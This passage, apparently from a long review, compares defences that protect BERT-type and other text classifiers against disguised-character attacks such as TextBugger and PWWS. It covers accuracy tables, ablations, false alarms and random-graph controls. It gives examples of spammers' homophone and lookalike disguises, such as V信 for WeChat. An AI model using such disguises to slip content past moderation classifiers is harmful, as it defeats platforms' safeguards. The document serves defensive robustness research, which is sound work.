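| TextShield | LSTM | Abuse | 86 | 85 | −1 |
| TextShield | LSTM | Pornography | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| Robust Encodings | BERT | English film reviews | 93.8 | 83.1 | −10.7 |
| Robust Encodings | BERT | English inference (MNLI) | 84.6 | 69.1 | −15.5 |
| Robust Encodings | BERT | Average of six tasks | 86.2 | 76.1 | −10.1 |
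| Synonym Encoding | BERT | English film reviews | 92.3 | 89.5 | −2.8 |
| Synonym Encoding | BERT | English news | 94.6 | 94.1 | −0.5 |
| Synonym Encoding | BERT | Questions by topic | 77.7 | 76.2 | −1.5 |

Zhang and colleagues applied RoChBert to four pretrained models, using three kinds of altered training text with each. Across the two review datasets and the news articles, the 36 changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.06 points to a gain of 1.17. On OCNLI, all four models lost 2.2 to 4.2 points when the altered texts came from PWWS or TextBugger. Even a spelling corrector lowered their accuracy less there, by at most 1.25 points.

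The abstract of *RoChBert* doesn't reflect these losses. The 93.30% accuracy it highlights is for film reviews, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge only in an appendix that training on altered texts affects accuracy on OCNLI "in some degree". Those losses came from altering the first sentence of each pair in the training texts. Altering the second sentence instead led to an average loss of under two points.

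TextShield's loss on ordinary text depends on how the system combines its vectors. Li and colleagues report a loss of less than 1% for the full system, which roughly matches the version in the table. The version that joins the vectors at the start lost two points in all four tests. Spelling correctors did worse on the same posts, and Pycorrector lost two to four points. In the AdvGraph study the corrector lost only 0.6 to 1.0 points, perhaps because film comments and spam contain fewer insults for it to wrongly treat as errors.

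RoCBert scored highest on four of the five tasks. On CMNLI it scored below Ernie-gram, a model trained to predict hidden phrases and names as well as single characters. The large versions of the two models scored nearly the same on that task, at 82.38% and 82.36%.

### Where gains could come from

The graph could help with rare characters, because training seldom adjusts their ordinary vectors. A character's graph vector depends on its neighbours in the graph, so it is just as good for a rare character as for a common one. Ordinary comments also contain accidental errors. Most people type Chinese by entering pinyin and picking a character from a list, so a mistyped character often sounds like the intended one.

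This could explain why AdvGraph helped the LSTM, whose ordinary vectors Li and colleagues trained from scratch. It doesn't explain why the CNN gained nothing, since the CNN should have had the same trouble with rare characters. The LSTM's 2.1-point gain on spam may also come partly from better detection of any disguises already present in the real spam.

Li and colleagues also take higher confidence as a sign that AdvGraph separates the categories better. On film comments, the CNN's average confidence rose from 0.873 to 0.898 while its accuracy fell slightly. They averaged confidence only over correctly classified texts, so the increase doesn't show whether the classifier also became more confident in its mistakes.

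For RoChBert, the gains on ordinary text seem to come mainly from extra training texts. On DMSC, adding the graph to BERT by simple concatenation raised accuracy from 93.02% to 93.05%, while training on altered texts without the graph raised it to 93.85%. Doing both raised it to 94.15%. The full system, which replaces concatenation with transformer layers, scored 92.75%. Adversarial training also raised clean accuracy in nine of twelve tests in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*.

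Su and colleagues provide better evidence that sound and shape themselves can help. They pretrained small versions of RoCBert on the same million texts and tested them on unaltered TNEWS headlines. The full model scored 55.38%, compared with 54.71% without the sound vectors and 53.35% without the shape vectors. When the shape vectors skipped their own preliminary training, the model scored 53.29%, no better than without them. This comparison avoids the problem that RoCBert had far more pretraining text than some competitors, but it covers only one dataset.

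### How merging similar forms loses information

Classifiers using the encodings were less accurate on ordinary text in every published comparison. When words share a code, a classifier learns to treat it like the most common of them, because that word supplies most of the training examples. Jones and colleagues point out that this reduces accuracy on sentences containing the rarer words.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary text depends on how many variants the encoding has to cover. Jones and colleagues also built an encoding for attackers who can only reorder a word's interior letters. It kept 81.4% accuracy against the worst possible reordering, so its accuracy on clean text must be at least that high. It therefore lost at most 4.8 points, less than half of what the balanced clusters lost in covering insertions, deletions and substitutions as well. This encoding merges far fewer words because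 few English words differ only in the order of their interior letters.

Synonym encoding lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Its creators tested whether merging synonyms removes distinctions that matter by replacing 10% of the words in news articles with random words from the dictionary. An ordinary CNN lost only 2.4 points, which they found reassuring. But the classifier only had to choose between four broad subjects, and a news article usually has many words that indicate the right one. The result is also less reassuring because synonym encoding lowered the CNN's accuracy on the same dataset by 2.6 points, about as much as the random replacements did.

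Fusion cost much less than encoding on sentiment and news, probably because AdvGraph and RoChBert keep the ordinary vectors alongside the graph.

### Why inference might suffer more

Nobody has tested why RoChBert lost accuracy on OCNLI but not on reviews, but one possible reason is that small differences matter more in inference. The characters 买 ("buy") and 卖 ("sell") are both spelt *mai*, and the second is the first with two extra strokes on top. If one sentence says that a man bought a house and the other says that he sold it, the label depends on a difference that a graph of similar characters reduces. A hotel review usually expresses its opinion several times, so confusing one pair of characters seldom changes the label.

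Training on altered texts could make this worse by introducing wrong labels. For example, a sentence pair might be "he bought three books" and "he bought some books". If an attack replaces 买 (buy) with 卖 (sell) in the first sentence, it becomes "he sold three books", which makes sense but no longer implies the second. RoChBert would still train on the pair with its original label. PWWS and TextBugger are especially likely to cause such errors because they target the most influential words.

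The smaller losses with random replacements fit this explanation, because all the OCNLI runs used the same graph and the same kind of fusion. But Zhang and colleagues also allowed at most 10% of the characters in those texts to change, instead of 30%, which is about two characters instead of seven in a first sentence of average length. The lower limit alone might account for the smaller losses.

Knowledge of sound and shape doesn't seem to harm inference by itself. In the same tests, ChineseBERT, which has sound and shape vectors but no training on altered text, scored 73.20% on OCNLI, higher than every undefended model.

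The English results also suggest that the losses don't come only from having to compare two sentences. With the balanced clusters, BERT lost 15.5 points on MNLI and 11.9 on RTE, a smaller inference task, compared with 10.7 on film reviews. But it lost only 3.9 and 6.3 points on two tasks that involve judging whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. Words that match in both sentences still match after encoding, which may be enough to recognise many paraphrases, while inference more often depends on how the sentences differ.

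Too little training data could be another cause. Zhang and colleagues used only 9,985 pairs from OCNLI, so low-quality altered examples may have had more influence than in a larger set. When Jones and colleagues added random typing errors to BERT's training texts, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on both film reviews and MNLI, but by 7.6 points on RTE, which has only about 2,500 training pairs.

### How much could be chance

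None of these studies reports repeated training runs or error bars for clean accuracy. Training the same network again from a different random starting point gives a slightly different score, and so does testing it on a different sample of texts. For a true accuracy p and n test texts, the standard error from sampling is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

ChnSentiCorp has 1,200 test reviews, so a score of 95% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and RoChBert's gain of 0.50 points is only six reviews. A real loss of one point could easily go unnoticed in a test of this size, so the results can't establish that RoChBert doesn't lower sentiment scores. TextShield's one-point losses are equally uncertain, since each comes from about 2,000 test texts and Li and colleagues rounded the scores to whole percentages.

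The OCNLI losses are less likely to be noise. With 2,950 test pairs, the standard error of a difference between two separate scores is about 1.2 points, and BERT lost 3.81 and 4.23 points. This standard error excludes variation between training runs, but the other three pretrained models lost accuracy too. The losses from synonym encoding are smaller but also look real, because all twelve scores fell and the test sets contain between 7,600 and 50,000 texts.

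### False alarms on harmless text

Clean accuracy combines two kinds of error that have very different consequences. A missed spam message annoys its readers, while a false alarm may remove a harmless comment or penalise its writer. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. In a test set that is half spam, like SpamAds,

accuracy = ½ × (share of spam caught) + ½ × (1 − false alarm rate).

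On a test set that is half spam, a defence that raises both the share of spam caught and the false alarm rate by two points leaves accuracy unchanged. On a million real comments of which 1% are spam, the same defence would catch 200 more spam comments but flag 19,800 more harmless ones. The CNN's accuracy stayed at 92.8% with AdvGraph, but both rates could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Li and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, so we can't tell which happened.

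The added knowledge is most likely to mislead the classifier on harmless text that contains a common disguise. For example, a Chinese review praising a restaurant's spinach contains the same two characters that some advertisers use to disguise the word "gambling". AdvGraph's graph links those characters to the ones for "gambling" in both cases, so the classifier has to use the surrounding words to distinguish them.

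Average accuracy over thousands of comments can easily hide a defence's failure on harmless comments that contain particular words. If one in 200 harmless comments in a balanced test contained such a word, and the defence wrongly flagged all of them, accuracy would fall by only 0.25 percentage points. The same fault could block every comment about spinach on a cooking forum.

### A test that would settle the matter

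A fair test would train four versions of each classifier: one with the added knowledge, one with altered training texts, one with both, and one with neither. Training each version about ten times would show how much the scores vary by chance. The tasks should include inference as well as sentiment and topic classification, and random and targeted changes to the training texts should have the same limit.

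The test also needs harmless texts that contain real words spammers use as disguises, such as recipes with spinach and comments about camphor trees. It should pair these with spam and abuse that use the same words as disguises, so that a classifier can't succeed by memorizing a list of those words. Researchers could then set each classifier to catch the same share of spam and abuse and compare false alarm rates. With about 4,000 harmless texts, they would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 2% to 3%.

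## Whether one representation serves many tasks without retraining

A platform usually runs several classifiers, perhaps one for spam, another for abuse and a third for sorting posts by topic, and disguised characters can mislead all of them. A defence that worked for every task without further training would save a lot of effort. Li and colleagues claim something close to this for AdvGraph. They call its representation of adversarial knowledge "task-agnostic" and say it can be reused in any Chinese-language model "without retraining".

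The paper uses the term "adversarial representation" for two things, and a developer can reuse only one of them across tasks without retraining. The first is the table of node vectors, which a developer can copy from one classifier to another because building it doesn't involve any task. The second is E_g, the single vector that the graph encoder computes from a whole text. That encoder is trained on labelled spam or labelled film comments, so a new task needs a new encoder.

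Reuse can mean any of four things:

- keeping the knowledge itself, such as the node vectors or a table of codes;
- keeping the layers that combine the knowledge with the text;
- keeping the whole classifier, so that it handles a new task with no training at all;
- moving to another language.

### What each defence keeps

| Defence | Knowledge | Layers that combine it with the text | Rest of the classifier | Language |
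|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGraph | Same table for every task | New training for each task | New training for each task | Chinese |
| RoChBert | Same table for every task | New training for each task, partly on altered texts | Fine-tuning for each task | Chinese |
| RoCBert | Learned in pretraining | Learned in pretraining, then fine-tuning for each task | Fine-tuning for each task | Chinese |
| Robust Encodings | Same codes for every task | None needed | Fine-tuning for each task, on encoded text | English |

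All of these defences need some training for each new task. They all reuse the knowledge, although AdvGraph may do so only in part. Li and colleagues don't say whether training AdvGraph on a task also adjusts its node vectors. If it does, each classifier ends up with its own version of them. RoChBert avoids this by freezing the vectors.

RoChBert's other layers would be hard to carry over to a new task. It joins the node vectors of the whole text end to end before compressing them, so the compressing layer has separate weights for each position. A layer built for texts of 50 characters has no weights for the 51st, so a developer would have to pad or cut every task's texts to the same length. Even then, weights learned for the tenth character of a film comment may be no use for the tenth character of a news article. The next layer takes BERT's vectors as input, which change whenever the developer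 fine-tunes BERT.

In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate RoChBert for every combination of four datasets, four BERT-type models and three attacks, 48 in all. Each needed altered texts made by attacking that model on that task. The limit on how much of a text the attack may change also depends on the task. They recommend a low limit when the texts are long or the classifier isn't very accurate, and a higher one when the texts are short.

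RoCBert comes closest to reusing the layers that combine the knowledge with the text, because it learns them before a task is chosen. Zhang and colleagues object that its robustness "may not be maintained" after fine-tuning, but they don't test this. Su and colleagues' results suggest that much of the robustness remains. After fine-tuning on unaltered texts, RoCBert's accuracy under Argot's attacks was 10 to 22 points higher than BERT's on all five tasks.

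### The same graph on different Chinese tasks

Li and colleagues tested AdvGraph on spam detection and film comments, with a CNN and an LSTM for each. The same method of building vectors reduced TextBugger's success rate in all four combinations, from between 70% and 77% to between 39% and 43%. But both tasks involve sorting short posts by ordinary users into two categories, which is a narrow basis for a claim about any Chinese model.

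Zhang and colleagues' tests cover a wider range. The table shows results for BERT when TextBugger can change up to 20% of each text. The figures for accuracy under attack are approximate because they are calculated from their success rates and clean accuracy. For OCNLI, the attack changes only the first sentence of each pair.

| Dataset | Success rate, BERT | Success rate, RoChBert | Accuracy under attack, BERT | Accuracy under attack, RoChBert |
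|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp (reviews) | 69.3% | 34.9% | 29% | 62% |
| DMSC (film comments) | 60.2% | 29.2% | 37% | 66% |
| THUCNews (news topics) | 43.2% | 9.1% | 56% | 89% |
| OCNLI (inference) | 36.0% | 24.2% | 46% | 51% |

RoChBert raised accuracy under attack by about 30 points on the first three datasets but by only 5 on OCNLI. The attack's success rate fell less on OCNLI, and the loss of clean accuracy offset part of the gain. A developer can use the same graph for natural language inference but shouldn't expect as much protection as it gives to reviews.

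The benefit extended to other pretrained models. With the same limit on changes, RoChBert lowered TextBugger's success rate in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by 12 to 43 points. When the attack replaced randomly chosen words instead, the success rate rose in nine of the 16, though it never exceeded 12% with RoChBert.

These results can't show how much the graph alone would protect a new task, because every version of RoChBert also trained on altered texts from its own task. All the tasks also require a single label for the whole input. RoChBert might work less well for finding names in a text, which requires a decision about each character, because it gives every position the same summary of the graph vectors. Zhang and colleagues say they couldn't test more tasks because Chinese datasets are less varied in kind than English ones and uneven in quality.

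### One encoding on six English tasks

Jones and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of reuse. They built one table of codes from word frequencies in general American English and used it unchanged for six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests. For each task, they fine-tuned BERT on the ordinary training texts, converted into codes, and needed no altered texts.

The table gives accuracy under attack. The corrector is a small neural network. The last column gives the share of test texts for which every permitted misspelling produces the same encoding, so an attacker can't change what BERT receives.

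| Task | BERT | BERT with corrector | BERT with encoding | Texts with one possible encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 8.7% | 53.2% | 80.7% | 65.6% |
| Same meaning, news sentences (MRPC) | 10.0% | 30.1% | 80.9% | 50.0% |
| Same meaning, questions (QQP) | 17.4% | 52.0% | 81.4% | 62.7% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.7% | 23.0% | 62.8% | 35.4% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 0.7% | 32.3% | 71.9% | 36.6% |
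| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 1.8% | 21.3% | 49.8% | 25.2% |

The encoding did best on every task, even though its test was harder. For the encoding, a text counts as correct only if BERT classifies it correctly under every permitted misspelling, while the figures in the other two columns come from a limited search for misspellings that cause errors.

Jones and colleagues describe this kind of corrector as reusable too, but they trained a separate one on each task's texts. One shared encoding therefore beat six specialised correctors. The correctors were at a disadvantage, though, because their vocabulary was only 10,000 words, while the encoding was built from 100,000.

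On RTE, the encoding made BERT hard to mislead but not very useful. BERT scored about 50% with the encoding and 1.8% without it. However, RTE's two labels are about equally common, so a classifier that always gave the same label would also score about 50%, and no misspelling could change its answer.

RTE also has the fewest texts with only one possible encoding, probably in part because its texts are long. If each word had a 98% chance of keeping its code however the attacker misspelled it, about 67% of 20-word texts would have only one possible encoding (0.98²⁰), but only 30% of 60-word texts would (0.98⁶⁰). The same table of codes can therefore protect short reviews better than long passages.

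Tasks also differ in which distinctions they need. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the numbers 2 and 6 can share a code if the task is to tell odd from even, but not if it is to find the remainder after dividing by three, which is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. A developer who builds an encoding before knowing the tasks can't tell which distinctions will matter. Jones and colleagues try to keep frequent words apart in general, and accept that this will suit some tasks better than others.

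Their encoding for words with reordered letters lost much more accuracy on some tasks than on others. It gives every reordering of a word the same code, so an attacker can't change the result by reordering letters, and any loss of accuracy comes from giving different words the same code or failing to recognise a word. Compared with ordinary BERT on clean text, it lost 0.6 points on film reviews and nothing on MRPC, but 8.4 on MNLI and 9.7 on RTE.

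Jones and colleagues chose one setting of the main encoding, γ, which balances stability against fidelity, to maximize worst-case accuracy on film reviews. They then kept it at 0.3 for the other five tasks, where worst-case accuracy averaged 69.4%, compared with 71.3% across all six. The encoding therefore didn't depend on tuning for each task, though choosing γ again for a new task might improve results.

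### Classifying without any labelled examples

A zero-shot classifier handles tasks it was not trained on with labelled examples, often by comparing the text with the names or descriptions of the categories. A developer could therefore reuse the same classifier for a new task by changing only the list of categories.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot text classification with knowledge resources under label-fully-unseen setting*, built a zero-shot text classifier from a transformer and two external knowledge sources, WordNet and ConceptNet. ConceptNet is a network that links everyday concepts by relations such as what an object is used for. They applied the classifier to general and specialised datasets without adapting it to any of them, and report that it outperformed earlier systems.

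Wang and colleagues also used relations from the knowledge bases to generate adversarial examples, to make the model more robust. The abstract reports better classification but doesn't mention testing the model under attack. Doing well on unfamiliar topics is a different ability from resisting deliberate changes, so this result isn't evidence that a zero-shot classifier can withstand disguised text.

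WordNet and ConceptNet connect words mainly by meaning, so examples made from them might teach a model that "film" and "movie" are interchangeable, but not that 樟 can replace 障.

### Text that the shared knowledge doesn't cover

A table of vectors can help with a task only if it contains the characters that attackers use. StoneSkipping's graph is large but covers only about half of all Chinese characters, and RoChBert's covers less than a sixth.

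RoChBert leaves characters out of its graph if they are very rare or don't resemble any other. Omitting characters with no lookalikes or sound-alikes does little harm, since an attacker has few ways to use them, but omitting rare ones is riskier because BERT's vectors for them are poorly trained and the graph can't compensate.

Extending the graph doesn't necessarily require more labelling. AdvGraph's image network can process a picture of any character, including those outside the 3,000 it was trained on, and a dictionary supplies the pinyin. Sharing one embedding table among ten classifiers saves work at first, but if the developer replaces the table with the output of a new node2vec run, all ten need retraining.

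A graph that links characters by how they sound or look has no edge for some new disguises, such as an emoji or nickname whose connection to the original word depends on a shared joke.

Latin letters are a more common problem. Chinese spammers often write V信 for 微信 (WeChat), because the name of the letter V sounds like *wei*. RoChBert's graph has no node for V. BERT can still learn what V信 means if the training texts contain it, but that protection comes from the task's own data and doesn't carry over to other tasks.

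Robust Encodings also has gaps, because its codes cover only 100,000 known words and their permitted misspellings, which change letters inside the word. "M0vie", written with a zero, isn't a permitted misspelling, so it would probably get the code for unknown words. BERT would then receive only a marker for a missing word and would have to infer the word from context. The same can happen to unaltered names and slang outside the vocabulary.

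### Moving to another language

Li and colleagues tested AdvGraph only on Chinese. They argue that the basic idea could extend to languages such as English, but they leave the test to future work, and nobody seems to have published one since. A developer working in such a language would have to build a new graph and couldn't reuse the node vectors, because they represent Chinese characters.

Jones and colleagues had already built part of such a graph by linking easily confused English words, though they used the links to group words, not to learn vectors. Their results show that knowledge of variants can protect an English classifier, but they don't show that AdvGraph's fusion of two kinds of vector would work.

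English also poses a practical difficulty because BERT splits uncommon English words into pieces, and a misspelling can change the number of pieces. Chinese BERT models usually treat each character as one unit, so replacing 障 with 樟 leaves the number of units the same. Jones and colleagues cite the changing number of pieces as a reason why some forms of adversarial training don't work with BERT. It would also make it harder to match each piece with a vector from a graph of words. A graph of letters would avoid the problem of unknown words, but the classifier would then have to work out the intended word from the letters.

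Japanese might be easier to start with because it shares many characters with Chinese. Some of the shape edges could carry over, but a developer would have to rebuild the sound edges from Japanese pronunciations.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures robustness on a new task while keeping fixed both the knowledge and the layers that combine it with the text. This test would be fairly simple to run with AdvGraph. Researchers could train the system on film comments, freeze the node vectors and both encoders, and train only a new final layer on unaltered texts from another task. They would then compare the new classifier's accuracy under attack with that of an AdvGraph trained entirely on the new task.

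The comparison also needs a version without the graph, with its text encoder frozen in the same way. An encoder trained on film comments may do badly on news for reasons unrelated to disguised characters, and this version would show how badly. For RoChBert, researchers would have to freeze BERT as well, because fine-tuning it would change the input to the fusion layers.

The new tasks should range from similar to very different, such as hotel reviews, news topics and inference. If the frozen layers protected all three nearly as well as newly trained layers, developers could prepare the defence once and add only a small final layer for each task. If the protection disappeared, they could still reuse the table of vectors but would have to retrain the defence for every classifier.

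## How much the knowledge itself contributes

RoChBert and RoCBert both combine information about sound and shape with training on altered texts, so readers can't tell from their overall scores which of the two makes them robust. The altered texts also contain knowledge of variants, because a program makes them from lists of characters that sound or look alike. A classifier that trains on 智樟 with the label "abusive" learns from an example the same information that a graph records as an edge. Experiments need to test whether adding the knowledge as vectors helps when the training texts already contain it as examples.

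### The case for adversarial training

Adversarial training needs no graph or extra layers, and it adds no computation once the classifier is in use. It can cover any disguise that a program can generate, including split characters and V信 for 微信, which RoChBert's graph leaves out. It teaches the classifier the right label for disguised text directly, whereas a graph helps only if the classifier learns to use it.

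In the tests by Su and colleagues, training other models on the same attack used in the test brought them about level with RoCBert. On four of the five tasks, the other model was MacBERT or Ernie-gram, neither of which has vectors for sound or shape. This training can apparently make up for not having them. But RoCBert improved further when it received the same training, so the vectors and the training don't fully replace each other.

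Zhang and colleagues compared RoChBert with ordinary adversarial training on the ChnSentiCorp reviews. The table gives attack success rates with and without the 20% limit on the share of characters changed.

| Attack | Limit | BERT | Adversarial training | RoChBert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | None | 83.62% | 70.67% | 65.18% |
| PWWS | 20% | 67.66% | 50.27% | 31.63% |
| TextBugger | None | 97.45% | 96.36% | 64.45% |
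| TextBugger | 20% | 69.26% | 64.09% | 34.92% |
| Random words | None | 52.77% | 36.18% | 39.49% |
| Random words | 20% | 8.19% | 16.24% | 10.98% |

Adversarial training hardly helped against TextBugger but did slightly better than RoChBert against unlimited random replacements. The number of altered texts probably doesn't explain RoChBert's advantage against TextBugger. TextBugger succeeds on nearly every review, so ordinary adversarial training would have used about 9,000 altered texts, almost as many as RoChBert did.

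The result could be due to any of three differences between RoChBert and ordinary adversarial training: the graph, the extra transformer layers, or the training on intermediate texts from each attack. Zhang and colleagues, however, take the result as a sign that fusion is important.

### RoChBert without some of its parts

Zhang and colleagues also tested partial versions of RoChBert, using BERT, the DMSC film comments and the TextBugger attack. In the table, "joined" means they concatenated the graph's summary of the text with BERT's vectors, without the transformer layer that mixes the two in the full system. The last column gives the average share of characters that successful unlimited attacks changed.

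| Version | Success, no limit | Success, 20% limit | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.75% | 60.19% | 13.79% |
| Graph, joined | 71.53% | 50.32% | 16.40% |
| Altered training texts | 68.01% | 48.01% | 17.56% |
| Graph, joined, and altered training texts | 73.16% | 19.36% | 40.69% |
| Full RoChBert | 36.36% | 29.22% | 12.43% |

With the 20% limit, the graph alone lowered the success rate by 9.9 points and the altered texts alone lowered it by 12.2. Using both lowered it by 40.8 points, compared with about 22 if their effects had only added up, so the two seem to reinforce each other. That makes sense, because altered texts give the classifier examples in which the graph helps.

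Without the limit, however, adding the graph to the altered texts raised the attack success rate from 68.01% to 73.16%. The last column helps explain both results. Attacks on the joined version usually succeeded only after changing much of the text, on average about 26 characters in a 64-character comment. Few readers could probably recover the original after that many changes, so many of these texts may not count as adversarial.

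About 80% of the successful attacks on the full RoChBert system stayed within the limit, compared with 26% of those on the joined version. Attacks on the full system therefore tend to succeed early or fail.

Zhang and colleagues prefer the full RoChBert system because both attack success rates against it are fairly low. But if altered texts must stay readable, the limited attack is the better test, and under it the simpler version's accuracy works out at about 76%, against 66% for full RoChBert. The simpler version was also 1.4 points more accurate on ordinary comments.

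These results come from one model, one dataset and one attack, with no repeated training runs. Zhang and colleagues' four undefended models have similar designs and differ mainly in their pretraining, yet TextBugger's success rate against them on the same film comments ranged from 78.75% to 99.79% without the limit and from 53.90% to 76.33% with it. The effect of the graph alone is smaller than either range, so it could easily be due to chance, but the 40.8-point reduction is much harder to explain that way.

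The altered training texts also had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues made them with the same substitutions as the test attacks. In another test, they trained RoChBert on texts from TextBugger and attacked it with PWWS. With the 20% limit, PWWS succeeded on 27.27% of film comments, compared with 46.70% when the training texts came from PWWS. The protection therefore doesn't depend on training with the attack program used in the test. But both programs draw on the same replacements and differ only in how they choose which words to replace. Zhang and colleagues also didn't repeat this test without the graph, so the result doesn't show whether the graph helped.

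### RoCBert without some of its parts

Su and colleagues also attacked the small versions of RoCBert that they had pretrained on the same million texts. The table shows results on TNEWS headlines under Argot's attacks. The last column, calculated from the other two, approximates the attack success rate, which adjusts for differences in clean accuracy.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
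|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 55.38% | 44.59% | 19.5% |
| No sound vectors | 54.71% | 42.08% | 23.1% |
| No shape vectors | 53.35% | 41.86% | 21.5% |
| Shape vectors without preliminary training | 53.29% | 40.08% | 24.8% |
| Contrastive loss only | 54.97% | 39.25% | 28.6% |
| Letters grouped into word pieces | 55.40% | 35.67% | 35.6% |
| No contrastive loss | 54.63% | 33.75% | 38.2% |

Removing the contrastive loss, which pulls altered sentences towards their originals, lowered accuracy under attack by 10.8 points. Removing the sound vectors lowered it by only 2.5 points, and removing the shape vectors by 2.7. Most of the robustness in this test therefore came from pretraining on altered text.

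The contrastive loss needs suitable altered text to work. Su and colleagues also tried SimCSE, which compares two encodings of the same unaltered sentence, each made with different parts of the network switched off at random. SimCSE rarely helped against attacks. Knowledge of variants therefore seems to matter in RoCBert, but mainly because the program that alters the sentences uses it.

Su and colleagues consider sound less important than shape because removing the shape vectors lowered accuracy more. But removing the shape vectors also lowered accuracy on unaltered headlines by two points. After adjusting for that drop, attacks were slightly more successful without sound than without shape, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

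The way the model splits words affected accuracy under attack more than either kind of vector did. RoCBert processes pinyin and foreign words one letter at a time. When Su and colleagues grouped letters into common pieces instead, accuracy under attack fell by 8.9 points, probably because changing one letter breaks up a familiar piece. A developer could split words into single letters without adding any external knowledge.

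The test does not include a version with both the sound and shape vectors removed. Removing both might reduce performance by more than 5.2 points, the sum of the separate losses, because each can partly compensate for the absence of the other. TNEWS is also an unusual choice for this test. It was the only task where ChineseBERT did much better than BERT under Argot's attacks, so the vectors may contribute even less on the other tasks.

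### What BERT has already learned about characters

Added knowledge can't help much if the model has already learned the same thing from ordinary text. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Glyph-Phonetic Information for Chinese Spell Checking*, tested this by training a small classifier on pairs of character vectors. In the test of shape, the classifier had to decide whether one character contains another, as 称 contains 尔. It scored 48.5% with random vectors, 75.2% with BERT's and 75.5% with ChineseBERT's.

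BERT was given no images of characters, so it must have learned about components from how people use the characters. This is plausible because Chinese characters that share a component often appear in similar sentences. Adding images gave ChineseBERT almost no advantage in this test, though recognising a component is a different task from recognising a lookalike character.

The results for pronunciation were different. When the classifier had to decide whether two characters have the same pinyin, ignoring tones, it scored close to chance with most models' vectors and clearly better with ChineseBERT's. This suggests that if only one kind of knowledge is worth adding to a Chinese model, it should be pronunciation.

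A model may contain knowledge without using it. In one of the paper's examples, someone writes that they are going to the south of the city to 贝 ("seashell") their grandmother. The intended character is 见 ("see"), which looks similar, but 接 ("pick up") also fits the sentence. A model that uses the shapes of characters should choose 见.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues collected sentences in which the context alone led a model to prefer a wrong character, then measured how often showing the model the misspelt character led it to prefer the correct one. Before training on spelling correction, BERT switched to the correct character in 34.57% of cases and ChineseBERT in 31.17%. They estimated that a model with no information about sound or shape would do so in 15.61%. ChineseBERT's extra vectors therefore gave it no advantage over BERT.

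How much the knowledge helps can depend on training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023) concludes that the sound and shape of characters help models built for spelling correction if developers combine them with the text sensibly. Such models train on misspelt sentences, which again suggests that the knowledge is most useful when the training data contains errors that require it.

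### The missing control

Adding a knowledge graph to a classifier also gives it more parameters and an extra input, either of which could make it harder to attack. To separate these effects from that of the knowledge itself, researchers would need to compare the real graph with one of the same size that has random edges.

The random graph should keep the same characters and give each one as many neighbours as before. A program can do this by repeatedly picking two edges and swapping their ends. For example, it could replace 障–樟 and 买–卖 with 障–卖 and 买–樟. The researchers would then run node2vec on the new graph and retrain the whole system with the same altered texts.

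Zhang and colleagues didn't report testing RoChBert with a random graph, so it is unknown how much their graph's content contributes. For the joined version under limited attack, the attack success rate was 48% with altered texts alone and 19% with the real graph added. If the rate were 45% with a random graph, the knowledge would account for 26 of the 29 points. If it were 22%, nearly all the improvement would come from something else.

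Results from RoCBert make it unlikely that the content of the added knowledge is irrelevant. RoCBert's shape vectors come from images, but without preliminary training, characters that look alike may not have similar vectors. The version with shape vectors that lacked this training did worse under attack than the version with no shape vectors, so extra parameters and an extra input weren't enough to help in that case.

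The other result comes from the StoneSkipping study, where node2vec vectors raised a small CNN's accuracy on disguised reviews by about ten points. The classifier had the same design with and without these vectors and never trained on variants, so extra layers or altered training texts can't explain the gain. Random edges would have given a new variant a vector unrelated to the character it replaced. The result is the best evidence that a graph of similar characters can itself improve robustness, though it comes from a simple classifier that lacks BERT's ability to use context.

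### When random facts work as well as true ones

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the random control on five systems that add facts about people, places and things. They replaced the facts relevant to each text with randomly chosen ones, in both training and testing, and ran each version five times. In most tests, the two versions scored within a point of each other.

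ERNIE, an English model separate from the Chinese model of the same name, was tested on assigning types to names. Its F1 score was 75.33 with relevant facts, 75.37 with random facts and 75.07 with random numbers instead of facts. BERT without any of these scored 73.56 in earlier work. Comparing only ERNIE and BERT would therefore suggest that the facts caused the improvement, when random numbers produced most of it.

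Fu and colleagues hypothesize that the additions work like data augmentation. In ERNIE, adding relevant facts, random facts or random numbers reduced the gap between the model's loss on its training texts and its loss on new ones, a sign that it was memorizing less.

Relevant facts did matter in one ERNIE test, identifying the relation between two names, where the score was 87.87 with relevant facts and 85.62 with random ones. But the correct answers in this dataset match relations in the knowledge base that supplied the facts, so the facts may have revealed the answer. When Fu and colleagues replaced the facts with short descriptions based on a much smaller set of concepts, the difference on the same dataset grew to 3.9 points. They conclude that models use knowledge better when it is limited and clean.

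This is a reason to doubt claims that rest only on a comparison with an undefended model, but it doesn't show that character graphs are useless. Fu and colleagues tested only unaltered text, where a classifier rarely needs the information that 樟 sounds like 障. A random graph might do no harm on unaltered text but fail completely under attack. BERT may also have learned many of the facts during pretraining, whereas it seems to learn little about sound. A graph of 7,707 characters is also closer to the small, clean source that worked than to a database with millions of entries.

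Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) used a different control in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained question-answering and recommendation systems with the correct knowledge graph, then altered every edge before testing. This had "little to no effect on performance", so the trained systems seemed to depend very little on the information in the graph.

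The same kind of test would be easy to run on RoChBert. Researchers could randomly shuffle the node vectors among characters in the trained system and attack it again. If its accuracy under attack stayed the same, the classifier would have to be ignoring the graph. A drop in accuracy would show that the classifier relies on the graph, but not that it needed a correct one, because a system trained with a random graph from the start might have learned to do without the graph.

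### A defence with no external knowledge

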